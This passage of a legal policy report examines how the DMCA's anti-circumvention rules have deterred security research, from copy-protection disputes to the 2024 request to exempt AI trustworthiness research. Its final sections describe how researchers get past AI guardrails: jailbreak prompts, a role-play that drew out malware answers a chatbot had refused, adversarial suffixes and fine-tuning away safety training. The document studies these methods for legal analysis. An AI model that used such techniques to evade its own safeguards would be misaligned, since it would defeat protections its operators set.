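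Corellium is a harder case than Corley or ElcomSoft because its customers included security researchers. Corley's magazine did no research, and ElcomSoft was selling a product to the public. Corellium sells virtual iPhones, copies of Apple's iOS operating system that run on ordinary servers, where a tester can pause and inspect them. Apple sued for copyright infringement in August 2019 and later added claims under both tool bans, sections 1201(a)(2) and 1201(b). It said it did not want to hinder good-faith research and objected to Corellium making a business out of Apple's software.

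In December 2020 Judge Rodney Smith, in Florida, ruled in Apple's suit against Corellium that Corellium's copying of iOS was fair use, partly because it helped researchers find security flaws. But he let Apple's DMCA claims go forward. Like Kaplan, he did not accept that fair use excuses someone who supplies a circumvention tool. The companies settled those claims in August 2021, shortly before trial. Apple appealed the copyright ruling, and in 2023 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the main fair use finding but sent some remaining questions back to the lower court. The companies then settled those too.

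Corellium therefore won on whether its customers' research justified the copying, but it had to settle the dispute over whether it could sell them the tools, which no court decided. A company that sells robustness tests for AI watermarks would be in a similar position under a tool ban with no research exception.

### Threats and delays over acts of circumvention

In October 2003 Alex Halderman, a first-year graduate student at Princeton, published a paper on MediaMax, a system meant to stop people from copying music CDs. MediaMax depended on a Windows feature that runs a disc's software automatically. Holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc prevented the software from installing, which left the music as easy to copy as on any other CD.

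Three days later SunnComm, which made MediaMax, announced that it would sue. Farber (2003) circulated its press release in *more on Update on Shift Key Breking CD Copy Protection Technology*. In much of the release, SunnComm made complaints unrelated to circumvention: that Halderman had misunderstood the product, damaged the company's reputation and cut its market value by more than $10 million. Under the DMCA, it alleged that he had disabled the MediaMax driver to make an unprotected copy, which would fall under the act ban, and had then named the hidden files that users could delete to do the same.

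SunnComm called this a "possible felony", but an academic paper would hardly meet the DMCA's commercial test for criminal liability. The company also accused him of disseminating the report in a way that facilitates infringement, as if that were itself an offence. The wording closely follows the DMCA's exception for encryption research, where courts must consider how a researcher spread the results when deciding whether the defence applies.

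SunnComm backed away from its original threat in less than a day. Its chief executive, Peter Jacobs, told a student newspaper that evening that a suit would not undo the damage and that he did not want to create "any kind of chilling effect on research" (Brodie, 2003, *Threat of lawsuit passes for student*). EFF, which had offered to represent Halderman, described the final withdrawal as the end of a week of on-and-off threats.

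Halderman kept working on copy protection after the threat, but he had been cautious even before it. The previous November, he had said that he was worried about presenting an undergraduate paper to scientists and that the DMCA made him word his research carefully.

Two years later Halderman told Felten that music CDs from Sony BMG were secretly installing dangerous software on people's computers. The software, called XCP, included a rootkit, a program that hides files and processes from the computer's owner. Viruses could also use the rootkit to hide. Sony BMG had distributed several million of the discs.

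The two researchers had to disable the rootkit to see what it was hiding, and they had to disable part of the rest of XCP to understand it. Felten (2013), in *How Terrible Copyright Law Hurts Security Research*, recalled that they feared a record company could call either step circumvention under section 1201(a)(1). They were confident of their results but afraid to admit they had done the research. They consulted lawyers and kept quiet for almost a month, until another researcher, Mark Russinovich, published a technical report on XCP. When nobody sued him, they went public.

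Sony BMG then recalled the discs and promised not to bring DMCA claims against legitimate research on its protection measures, according to an exemption request that Felten and Halderman (2005) sent to the Copyright Office. They argued that their own delay had left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary.

This is the best-documented case of the act ban delaying useful research, though Felten and Halderman had a reason to stress the harm, since they were asking for a change in the rules. But it must have been uncomfortable for security experts to admit that they had left the public unwarned, and Felten told the same story eight years later. The law was also not the only reason people learned of the rootkit late. The Finnish antivirus company F-Secure knew about it in late September and reported it to Sony BMG on 4 October without warning the public.

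Felten and Halderman did no more research on copy-protected CDs. Felten wrote that peer-reviewed research on copy protection declined at about that time and had not recovered by 2013. The DMCA may have contributed, but record companies were also giving up on copy-protected CDs after the scandal, which left less to study. He gave no figures that would separate the two explanations.

### An experiment in asking for permission

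In 2014 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, opposed an exemption for security research, arguing that the exemption's supporters had put "very little in the record" to show that the act ban was causing researchers to turn down good-faith testing. The BSA added that almost all software companies already had procedures for working with outside researchers.

Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) set out to test both claims in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. To test the claim about companies, they had four established researchers, two of them professors and two independent, ask 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to examine one of their products. About half of the requests expressly asked for permission to circumvent security mechanisms as the DMCA defines them. If a company ignored the email, most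 of the researchers followed up with a registered letter to its legal department.

Thirty-six companies replied, and 15 gave permission. Five refused, ten never reached a decision, and the team broke off six exchanges, mostly because the company wanted to talk by phone and the experiment allowed only written communication. Of the 15 that agreed, two set no conditions. Most wanted advance notice of any flaws, four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement.

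Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that 13 of 33 companies granted the professors' request, compared with two of 20 for the independent researchers. These figures exclude exchanges that were broken off and companies that may never have received the request. Mentioning the DMCA made no statistically significant difference, but one company declined because it did not want to waive its rights under the act.

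A company that ignores or refuses a request will not necessarily sue, so these figures measure only how many companies will promise in advance not to sue. They do count against the BSA's second claim, because only 18 of the 53 companies in the final analysis had a public policy on how to report flaws. But the sample was broader than the BSA's membership and included makers of toys, cameras and printers.

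Three researchers agreed to take part in the experiment and then withdrew, and two of them said they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with regularly. An unknown graduate student would probably get fewer replies than the two professors who stayed, who had more than 150 published papers between them.

### What researchers say they gave up

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested the BSA's other claim with an anonymous online survey. They invited 1,369 people who had posted to mailing lists about security flaws, and 110 who said they researched such flaws gave usable answers. To avoid leading respondents, they listed legal concerns among five possible reasons for not studying a particular product. The other four were the product's unpopularity, the time the work would take, a lack of data, and a lack of computing equipment.

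| Question | Result among the 110 respondents |
|---|---|
| Legal concerns had led them not to study a target | 38% agreed or strongly agreed |
| Had ever feared legal action over their research | 49% |
| Had ever received a legal threat over it | 22% |
| Had ever been a defendant over it | 2 people |

The law seems to deter some researchers a great deal and others hardly at all. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that legal concerns had deterred them from a target as they were, on average, to agree strongly about each of the other four reasons. They were also more divided about legal concerns, with 40 of the 110 strongly disagreeing. Even among those who had received a threat, 29 per cent strongly disagreed.

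About half of those who had feared legal action, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, said the fear had stopped or changed a project. More than 15 described giving up work on a target. Others finished the work but withheld the results. One destroyed the notes, and another wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade". Several published anonymously, which makes the information public but leaves the researcher without credit.

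A year earlier, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had coordinated a larger survey, which received 414 responses from researchers. Sixty per cent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. The question covered only what researchers do after finding a flaw, and 92 per cent said they generally did coordinate disclosure in some form. The NTIA concluded that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se" but might push researchers away from their usual practice, according to Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*.

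Park and Thomas (2026) give more detail about individual cases in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*. They interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had dealt with legal risk, and eight professionals who help people facing it. The interviews covered 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. Researchers described abandoning projects, avoiding whole areas of research and withholding findings.

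Some researchers also kept collections of undisclosed flaws because they were afraid to report them. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) calls this "stockpiling" and warns that it makes researchers a target for hackers and bribery. A stranger offered one participant a large sum for their collection and promised to keep quiet. The participant considered the offer but said they did not sell. If researchers stockpiled attacks on AI watermarks, companies would keep relying on watermarks they did not know were weak.

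*Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and journalists on the website DataBreaches.net, reports that 69 per cent of respondents, or their employers, had faced a threat of legal action. That is three times the 22 per cent in the 2017 survey, but it does not show that threats have tripled, because the newer question includes threats to employers and many of the respondents report on data breaches and criminal gangs, which itself attracts legal threats. The sample was also small. One newcomer made up about 5 per cent of the journalists, which implies that there were only around 20.

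The researchers in the 2016 and 2017 surveys mostly studied ordinary software and devices, years before AI companies began to watermark text. Their answers help show how researchers react to legal risk in general, but not how many people would now avoid testing an AI watermark.

### How far the surveys can be trusted

None of these samples is random. People who have faced legal threats are more likely to answer a survey about them. The NTIA's researcher survey was open to anyone with the web link, which Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016) shared with its readers. Park and Thomas sought out people who had experienced legal risk, so the share of their participants who had experienced it can't be used to estimate how common it is.

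In the 2017 survey, about 42 respondents agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target. If none of the 92 per cent of those invited who gave no usable answer had ever avoided a target for that reason, those 42 would be only 3 per cent of everyone invited. That assumption is extreme, and many of the people invited may not have been researchers at all, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on those missing answers.

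The survey is also biased toward understating deterrence. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues recruited people who had posted to public mailing lists about security flaws, so their sample leaves out students who chose a safer subject before posting, and probably many researchers who quit. It may also under-represent people so worried about the law that they don't discuss their work in public. A survey also can't easily measure the value of the lost projects. The public loses little when a researcher drops one product to study a similar one, but it may have lost a good deal from the month of silence about Sony BMG's software.

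It is also hard to tell which law is to blame. The 2017 survey covered "legal challenges" in general, and the threats respondents described included breaches of licence terms and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, treat contract law, the CFAA, copyright and section 1201 as separate sources of risk, but one project can involve all of them.

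Park and Thomas's participants mentioned contract law by far the most often, because ordinary testing can breach a product's terms of service. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA. The incidents they described go back more than thirty years, and Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, judge that researchers now understand the CFAA, DMCA and contract risks better and that some of these risks have "considerably improved". The DMCA now has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, although Pisaniello and colleagues report that it does not always reassure researchers.

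At most, these figures show that legal risk of all kinds has led a substantial minority of the researchers who answered to drop or change at least one project. The DMCA accounts for part of that, but this evidence doesn't show how much. The prominence of contract law is a problem for research on AI watermarks, because a research exception to a removal ban would leave an AI company's terms of use in force.

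### The argument that lawsuits are rare

Rights holders and their defenders have long replied that good-faith researchers have little to fear. In August 2002 the journalist Declan McCullagh published a column called "Debunking DMCA myths". A response in ACM's *Chilling effect of the DMCA* (2002) objected that McCullagh had overlooked the DMCA's ban on the act of circumvention.

The rights holders are right that lawsuits against researchers are rare. Only two of the 110 respondents in the 2017 survey had ever been defendants because of their research, and the survey did not establish that either case involved the DMCA. SunnComm dropped its threat to sue, Sony BMG promised not to sue, and the record industry said it had never intended to sue Felten. No court held an academic researcher liable in any of the five disputes.

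About 24 people in the same survey had received legal threats, 12 times as many as had been defendants. Pisaniello and colleagues found that threats are disruptive and expensive even when their legal basis is doubtful and no suit follows. One participant, who was threatened over graduate school research, expected to be "sued into oblivion" and lost weight. A lawyer told the researchers that simply appearing on a researcher's behalf is often enough to make a vendor drop the matter. Many of these threats must therefore be weak, but a researcher without a lawyer may not find that out.

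Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspect that companies treat university researchers better partly because suing a university looks bad and partly because a university has lawyers to defend its staff. But participants in the 2026 interviews reported more bad experiences than good ones with institutional lawyers, and one warned that they "are there to protect the university". Participants who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry.

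A low number of suits is also hard to interpret, because companies may tolerate research or researchers may avoid the companies most likely to sue. One respondent to the 2017 survey avoided products from any company that threatened researchers. A company with that reputation could go years without suing anyone while its products received less outside testing.

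## The DMCA exemption for security research

When Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, it included three permanent exceptions for researchers in section 1201, covering reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. Researchers found these too narrow and asked for wider permission through the exemption procedure held every three years. They won an exemption for music CDs in 2006 and a general one in 2015, which did not take effect for most devices until October 2016.

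### The permanent exceptions of 1998

Section 1201(f) is for programmers who want to make one program work with another. Someone with the right to use a program may bypass its access controls to find out what an independently written program needs to exchange information with it. They may also build tools for this and share both the tools and what they learn, as long as the only aim is to make programs work together. The exception rarely helps security researchers, because their aim is to find flaws.

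Section 1201(g) lets people circumvent access controls to study flaws in the encryption that protects copyrighted works. The text published by the U.S. Copyright Office sets four conditions. Researchers must have obtained their copy of the work lawfully, must need to circumvent the controls for the research, must have made a good-faith effort to get permission first, and must not infringe copyright or break any other law. The exception can still apply if the owner refuses permission.

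A judge must also consider how the researcher shared the results, particularly whether sharing them advanced knowledge of encryption or made infringement easier. Two other factors are whether the researcher studies, works or is trained in the field, and whether and when they sent the findings to the copyright owner. The statute doesn't say how much each factor counts. A researcher therefore has to bypass the protection first and may learn only in court whether the exception applied.

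Section 1201(j) covers testing a computer, system or network for security flaws with the authorisation of its owner or operator. A tester who infringes copyright or breaks another law loses the exemption. Judges consider whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's or operator's security, or shared them directly with the developer. These terms suit a consultant hired to test a company's network better than a professor who buys a device and wants to warn everyone else who owns one.

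The exceptions for encryption research and security testing do allow some tools. An encryption researcher may build one and give it to a collaborator or to someone checking the results. A security tester may distribute one, but only if it does not "otherwise violate" the tool ban, so it is hard to tell what the permission adds.

Felten had complained about the encryption exception since his dispute with the record industry, and Corley's lawyers had tried all three exceptions without success in the DeCSS case. In 2015 the Register of Copyrights agreed that the exceptions' limits and conditions made them inadequate for the security research that academics wanted to do, according to the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal.

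### From music CDs to all software

The first exemption for security research came out of the Sony BMG affair. Felten and Halderman asked for it on 1 December 2005, and it took effect almost a year later, on 27 November 2006, when Sony BMG had already recalled the discs.

Copyright owners opposed the request because they believed section 1201(j) already allowed such research. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2006), the Register replied that the exception might apply but that this was "not clear". She recommended an exemption because of that uncertainty and the seriousness of the problem. The copy-protection software had reached perhaps half a million computer networks, and malware writers had begun to exploit the rootkit within days of its discovery.

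The exemption applied only to music CDs, and only where the copy protection created or exploited a security flaw. Read literally, it did not protect a researcher who suspected that a CD's copy protection was dangerous, broke it, and found it harmless.

In the 2006 round, the Register also accepted that an exemption could depend on who used the work and why, as well as on the type of work. Until then, she had defined exemptions mainly by type of work, such as films or computer programs, so people could use an exemption for purposes quite different from the one it was granted for. The change made it possible to let security researchers break the locks on software without letting everyone else do so.

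In the 2015 round, academics asked for an exemption covering all software. EFF asked for one for vehicles, and a coalition of patients and researchers asked for one for implanted medical devices. Carmakers, medical-device companies and software companies opposed these exemptions. They argued that the permanent exceptions were enough, that manufacturers often authorised independent research, and that criminals could use published flaws to attack cars and medical devices. They also wanted any exemption to require researchers to give manufacturers enough notice of a flaw to fix it.

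The Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration had serious reservations about an exemption, while the NTIA wanted one for all computer programs. The Register found that the research was probably fair use and that access controls had hindered it. But she limited the exemption to consumer products, voting machines, land vehicles and implantable medical devices that no patient would use, because most of the evidence concerned these products. She did not want it to cover systems such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control.

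She also delayed the exemption by twelve months, except for voting machines, to give other agencies time to respond. She did not set a rule on telling manufacturers about security flaws, because opinion was too divided.

In December 2017 Felten and Halderman asked for fewer restrictions, arguing that the limits in the 2015 exemption were harming research. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices and the requirement of a "controlled" environment, according to *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, a summary by TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado. The Acting Register kept the condition that researchers obey all other applicable laws, because she was not persuaded that it hindered good-faith work.

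*DMCA Exemptions* (Durusau, 2018) quotes the 2018 text, which includes that condition. The version that the Librarian of Congress renewed in 2024, printed in full in the Federal Register (2024), does not include it. A renewal cannot change an exemption's wording, so the condition must have been removed in 2021.

| | 2015 | 2018 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers may test | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and some implantable medical devices | Software on any lawfully acquired device, or on another system with its owner's or operator's permission | Same as 2018 |
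| Where they may test it | A controlled environment designed to avoid harm | An environment designed to avoid harm | Same as 2018 |
| Does breaking another law end the exemption? | Yes | Yes | No, but the other law still applies |
| Delay before it took effect | Twelve months, except for voting machines | None | None |

The 2021 change matters because security research often raises questions under other laws. Under earlier versions of the exemption, a researcher who violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) also lost the exemption and could be liable under both the CFAA and the DMCA for the same test. Now the researcher faces only the CFAA claim.

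The current definition of good-faith security research requires the researcher to access a program solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The work must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm to people. The researcher must use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices the program runs on, or of those devices' users, and must not use or keep the findings in a way that makes copyright infringement easier.

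Suppose a researcher buys a home security camera, breaks the encryption on its software and finds that strangers can watch the video. The exemption covers breaking the encryption, and the researcher does not have to ask the manufacturer for permission or notify it before publishing. This is a considerable improvement on section 1201(g), which requires researchers to try to get permission, and section 1201(j), which favours people who report to the developer.

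The exemption is less useful if the program runs on someone else's server, because the researcher then needs permission from the server's owner or operator. AI companies usually run their watermark detectors on their own servers, so a researcher who got past a detector's login without the company's consent would not qualify. It is also debatable whether a watermark has a "security flaw" if rewording the text removes it. In 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against a separate exemption for research on bias in generative AI (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

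### What the exemption does not cover

Most importantly, the exemption does not cover tools. Researchers usually need a program to break a lock, but no such exemption can lift the bans on making and distributing these programs. Read strictly, the law could allow the camera's owner to break its encryption but not to write the program that does so. Sections 1201(g) and (j) expressly allow researchers to develop tools, but only if they meet those sections' conditions.

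The Librarian cannot fix this by granting a broader exemption. In the same 2015 round, the Register declined to let mechanics circumvent software locks on behalf of vehicle owners, partly because offering that service might conflict with the tool bans. She pointed out that Congress had to pass a separate law, the Unlocking Act, before other people could unlock a phone for its owner. Researchers who want to publish their software would probably need Congress to change the law too.

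The exemption also gives no protection under section 1202, the rule on copyright management information. That section has exceptions for some broadcasts and for government work, including work by contractors who secure government computers, but none for research. A researcher who strips a photographer's name from a file to test Content Credentials would therefore have to rely on the section's knowledge requirements.

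Finally, the exemption expires every three years unless the Librarian renews it. In 2006, supporters had to prove the need for each exemption from scratch. One exemption, granted in 2000 and 2003, had let people examine the secret lists of websites that filtering software blocked. In 2006 its supporters relied on their old evidence, and the Register recommended letting it lapse.

Renewal has become much easier since then. A December 2015 Federal Register notice quoted the Copyright Office's recommendation that Congress create a presumption in favour of renewing unopposed exemptions. The Office later introduced its own streamlined procedure, and nobody opposed the security research exemption in 2024. The Office will use the same procedure in the current round, for exemptions that would run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to its *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title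 17*.

Opponents can still make renewal harder. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Office put every exemption on the fast track except the one for repairing medical devices, which the manufacturer Philips and a trade group had objected to. Researchers who want different wording have to file a new petition and prove their case in full.

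### Green v. Department of Justice

Matthew Green, a computer science professor at Johns Hopkins University, was one of the academics who asked for the 2015 exemption. He had found flaws in car anti-theft systems and Apple's iMessage. He thought the exemption was too narrow, and in 2016 he sued the Department of Justice, arguing that section 1201(a) violated the First Amendment. He claimed that fear of liability had led him to avoid certain devices and had kept him from telling others about flaws and from selling a book about circumventing access controls.

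The inventor Andrew "bunnie" Huang joined the suit. He wanted to sell NeTVCR, a device that would let people record and edit high-definition video by bypassing the protection on it.

Green and Huang argued that the law violated their own rights and was also invalid for everyone. They said it was invalid for everyone because the bans blocked too much lawful speech and the exemption procedure made the Librarian of Congress a censor with the power to decide who could speak. In 2019 the district court dismissed the arguments that the law was invalid for everyone. It let the arguments about Green and Huang's own rights continue because the government had not yet shown that the law restricted only as much of their speech as necessary.

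The 2018 exemption permitted Green's research, so he stopped pressing his own claim against the act ban. He still worried that his book, which would include working code, might violate the tool ban. The district court thought this unlikely because he would write and market the book to teach readers about security research.

During the appeal, the government's lawyer told the judges, in answer to their question, that Green could publish the book even if readers could assemble a circumvention tool from its code. The D.C. Circuit held in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (Tatel, 2022) that this answer removed any credible threat of prosecution, so Green lacked standing to ask for an injunction.

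Green's claim ended much as Felten's had in 2001, when the other side's assurances persuaded a judge that there was no dispute to decide. The government's answer still helps anyone who wants to publish code in a book or paper, but it does not bind private companies, which can also sue under the DMCA.

Huang had a real dispute with the government but lost on the merits. The government accepted that code written for people to read is expressive, but Tatel held that the DMCA regulates code for what it does, not for any message it conveys. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict speech no more than that interest requires. It passed easily because NeTVCR would have let people copy almost anything a modern television can display.

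Green and Huang then dropped the claims about their own work and appealed only the dismissal of their argument that the law was invalid for everyone. To win on the ground that it blocked too much speech, they had to show that its unconstitutional uses far outweighed its lawful ones. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, Pillard (2024) found that they had not proved even one unconstitutional use. Much of what the law prohibits is simple piracy, such as hacking into a streaming service to listen for free. Pillard also rejected the idea that a right to make fair use of a work includes a right to access it, just as a theatre critic can't ignore a ban on photography because a picture would improve the review.

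Pillard rejected the censorship argument because people break digital locks for many reasons that have nothing to do with speech, such as repairing an alarm clock. She compared the ban on breaking such locks to a trespass law, which sometimes stops a protest but applies equally to birdwatchers and drug dealers.

After the ruling, a researcher could still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to a particular project, or that the Librarian refused an exemption because of the applicant's views. The court did not decide whether section 1201(a) applies to circumvention that has no connection with copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit held in 2004 that it does not, a reading that would protect much security research, but no other federal appeals court has adopted that view.

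People who challenged a ban on removing AI watermarks would face similar arguments, especially if the ban covered metadata or inaudible sounds. They might do better against a ban that covered text, because people usually remove a text watermark by rewording the passage, and choosing words is much closer to speech than breaking encryption is.

### Did the exemption end the chilling effect?

Pillard thought people might be less deterred if they could rely on an exemption instead of fair use. Someone who relies on fair use may not know whether it applies until after a trial, whereas an exemption sets out in advance what people may do. If that is right, the general exemption should have made researchers less afraid of the DMCA.

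Some evidence suggests that the exemption has helped researchers. Green stopped pressing his claim against the ban on the act of circumvention once he had the 2018 exemption, although he would have had trouble showing that the ban still harmed him. In the 2024 round, the petitioners told the Copyright Office that the exemption enabled vital security testing, and pointed to professors' work on voting machines, smartphones and equipment used in finance. They had an obvious reason to stress its value, but no company disputed it.

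Park and Thomas's interviewees also mentioned the DMCA less often than contract law or the hacking law, but that might have been true before 2015 too.

Other sources suggest that the fear continued. In a March 2017 white paper, the Center for Democracy & Technology still listed the DMCA among researchers' legal challenges (CDT, 2017). For most devices, though, the exemption had been in effect for only five months. The 2017 survey of researchers can't show whether the fear continued either, because respondents could have been thinking of projects they gave up years earlier.

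New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be A Crime*, an undated policy brief written after 2015, says good-faith researchers still work in fear of threats, lawsuits and criminal penalties. It attributes this fear largely to the DMCA and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but does not show how much is due to the DMCA alone. Pisaniello and colleagues provide more direct evidence, finding that the exemption does not always reassure researchers.

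None of these sources compared similar researchers before and after the exemption, so they don't show how much it reduced the chilling effect. Counting lawsuits would not help much, because companies rarely sued academics before 2015 either. The exemption has probably most helped people who test their own devices and publish their findings without code. Their legal position is now much clearer, although a manufacturer can still threaten them over a breach of contract.

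Little has changed for people who supply research tools. When Apple added DMCA claims to its suit against Corellium, the general exemption had been in force for about three years and covered software on any lawfully acquired device. Corellium could not use it as a defence because Apple had sued under the tool bans.

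## The 2024 request to exempt AI research

The exemption for security research lets people look for security flaws, but an AI system can do harm without having one. It may discriminate against housing applicants, for example, or reproduce an artist's work. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office to let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study bias, a request the Office called Proposed Class 4. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it, mainly because she doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything in the legal sense.

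### What the researchers wanted

Weiss did not take part in the hearing, and other supporters soon broadened the request. They included the Hacking Policy Council, represented by its founder, Harley Geiger; HackerOne, which supplies outside testers to businesses; and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), they wanted an exemption for all "trustworthiness research", meaning good-faith tests for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. Their proposed wording was modelled on the security research exemption and covered every kind of AI system.

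The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request. In a letter quoted in NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), it compared research on harmful outputs to the security research that already protects the public, and warned that the existing exemption might not cover research on harmful outputs.

The supporters named three kinds of safeguard. Many AI companies require users to have an account, which the company can suspend, and the terms often forbid bypassing safety measures. The companies also set rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, and add guardrails, which are meant to stop a system from giving harmful answers. Researchers test guardrails with "jailbreak" prompts, worded to draw out answers the system would normally refuse.

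Geiger described a typical case at the hearing on 17 April 2024 (transcript, U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024). A researcher tests a system for discrimination, and the company notices and suspends the account. The researcher opens another with a new email address, credit card and internet address, although the terms allow only one account per person. Geiger argued that this was circumvention.

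To win an exemption, the researchers had to argue that their methods might be illegal without one. Their opponents, most of whom represented copyright owners, replied that the methods probably weren't circumvention.

### Suspended accounts and fear of liability

Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, gave the most direct evidence of deterrence. He told the hearing that he and other researchers in his lab had considered testing a company's AI systems. They read the terms of service and emailed the company, which never replied. They still worried they could be liable for breaking the terms, or for opening a second account if the company suspended the first.

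Other researchers had lost accounts. Midjourney banned Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator could produce images resembling copyrighted works. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who tried to violate intellectual property rights. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the study he published with Gary Marcus. Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

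A team that studied jailbreak prompts left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension and partly because the experiment was in English and Baidu had optimised Ernie for Chinese. The team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble.

Ilona Cohen of HackerOne raised a different problem, which is that testers hired to examine a customer's product may find a fault in the underlying language model, which belongs to another company. The customer's permission doesn't cover that company's model, and Cohen said there was some concern about whether the testers should report the fault.

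More than 350 people also signed an open letter saying that fear of account suspensions and legal reprisals was holding back independent testing. Steven Englund, a lawyer for trade associations in film, music, games and news, searched the letter for mentions of circumvention or section 1201 and found none. Longpre answered that a community letter would not name particular statutes, and that legal liability was the signatories' main concern.

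This evidence shows that companies suspended researchers and that researchers worried about the law, but it includes no one who gave up a project specifically because of section 1201. Longpre came closest, but he described a general fear of liability that began with the terms of service.

### The opponents' case

No AI company opposed the request in its own name. The opponents included DVD CCA, which licenses the DVD encryption at issue in the DeCSS case, and AACS LA, which licenses the encryption for Blu-ray discs. Englund's clients included the RIAA, which had threatened Felten. ACT, a trade association for app makers, also objected.

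Opponents thought the exemption was far too broad. Englund warned that it could cover "any computer under the sun", including the login systems of Netflix and Spotify, which use AI to recommend films and music. Michael Ayers of AACS LA asked whether a researcher could break into a Blu-ray player that uses AI to sharpen pictures, to check whether it treated faces of different races differently. Geiger called this a "terrific example" of what the exemption should allow. His answer probably did not reassure companies that sell films on disc, because breaking into the player might also expose the films.

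The opponents also complained that nobody had explained what researchers would circumvent. David Taylor of DVD CCA knew of only one way to circumvent a password, a brute-force attack, in which a program tries many passwords until one works. None of the researchers had proposed that. Taylor added that supporters of the security research exemption had brought concrete examples to one proceeding after another.

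Morgan Reed of ACT pointed out that a company can't tell an unannounced researcher from a malicious hacker and has good reason to block both. Englund added that rate limits divide limited computing capacity among paying users. Geiger did not object to companies blocking accounts. He only wanted to protect researchers from a DMCA claim afterwards.

Reed agreed that testing for bias was important, but thought the Copyright Office was the wrong place to deal with it. He told Longpre that better communication might solve the problem, and that Longpre could have emailed him. Longpre replied that AI companies had too few staff to answer thousands of researchers, and that a few elite, well-connected labs got most of the special permissions. In the 2017 permission experiment, more than half of the companies never replied, which supports Longpre's argument.

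### Why the Register said no

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to research done without companies' permission on generative AI systems that they run on their own servers, because that was the situation the evidence described. The supporters had not shown that researchers faced comparable difficulty with downloadable models. Some of the supporters' evidence suggested that independent researchers preferred Meta's downloadable models because they could test them without risking an account.

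She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. Some programs in an AI system, such as the user interface, are probably protected by copyright, but she was less sure that getting past a guardrail gave the researchers access to any protected work. Someone who uses an online chatbot may never reach the model itself, because other programs pass messages between the user and the model.

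The supporters then had to show that section 1201 was obstructing their research. Perlmutter found that the obstacle was instead the companies' control over their own services. A company could suspend an account, change a model without notice or stop showing some of its outputs, regardless of the DMCA. Longpre and his co-authors had conceded much of this in their proposal for a safe harbor, writing that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions.

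Perlmutter also examined whether each technique met the DMCA's definitions of an access control and of circumvention. A login system clearly counts as an access control, and hacking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers planned to use valid passwords. Most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that entering a valid password does not circumvent a login system, even if the person has no right to use that password. Perlmutter concluded that opening a new account after a suspension was not circumvention either, but noted that she was not approving of the practice.

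Rate limits did not qualify as access controls because an access control requires users to supply something, such as a password, whereas a rate limit only requires them to limit their requests. The supporters had mentioned "backoff", in which a program waits longer after each error message before it tries again. Perlmutter thought this was closer to obeying a rate limit than evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explains to customers how to do it. The supporters had also mentioned switching between internet addresses, but an Indiana court had rejected a similar claim in 2016, in a case where a website blocked traffic from certain internet providers but visitors could still reach it through others.

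Guardrails were harder to classify because they work in several ways. Some are separate programs that check a user's request or the system's answer. Nvidia, for example, describes asking a second language model whether an answer is legal, ethical and harmless. Others are hidden instructions that a company adds to each request, or extra training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. Perlmutter found that none of them controlled access, because users could get an almost unlimited variety of prompts through without any special information.

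Perlmutter added that a jailbreak prompt does not disable a guardrail. In one study, a chatbot refused a question about malware and then answered it as part of a role-play. It seemed to process the second request like any other. She thought that adversarial suffixes, strings of seemingly random text that researchers add to a prompt, came closest to traditional circumvention, but even these might do no more than clever wording does. She also doubted that fine-tuning, which means retraining a model on new examples, would count as circumvention, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident.

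Her argument about guardrails is weaker than the one about accounts. Most prompts get through, so a guardrail doesn't control access to the whole system, but it may still block access to a particular thing inside it.

Perlmutter doubted that a section 1201 claim would succeed, so she wanted some concrete evidence that the law had deterred research, and the supporters had none. She did not require proof that a company had threatened to sue. Perlmutter also worried that an exemption could imply that anyone who used these techniques for another purpose was breaking the law.

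### NTIA's advice

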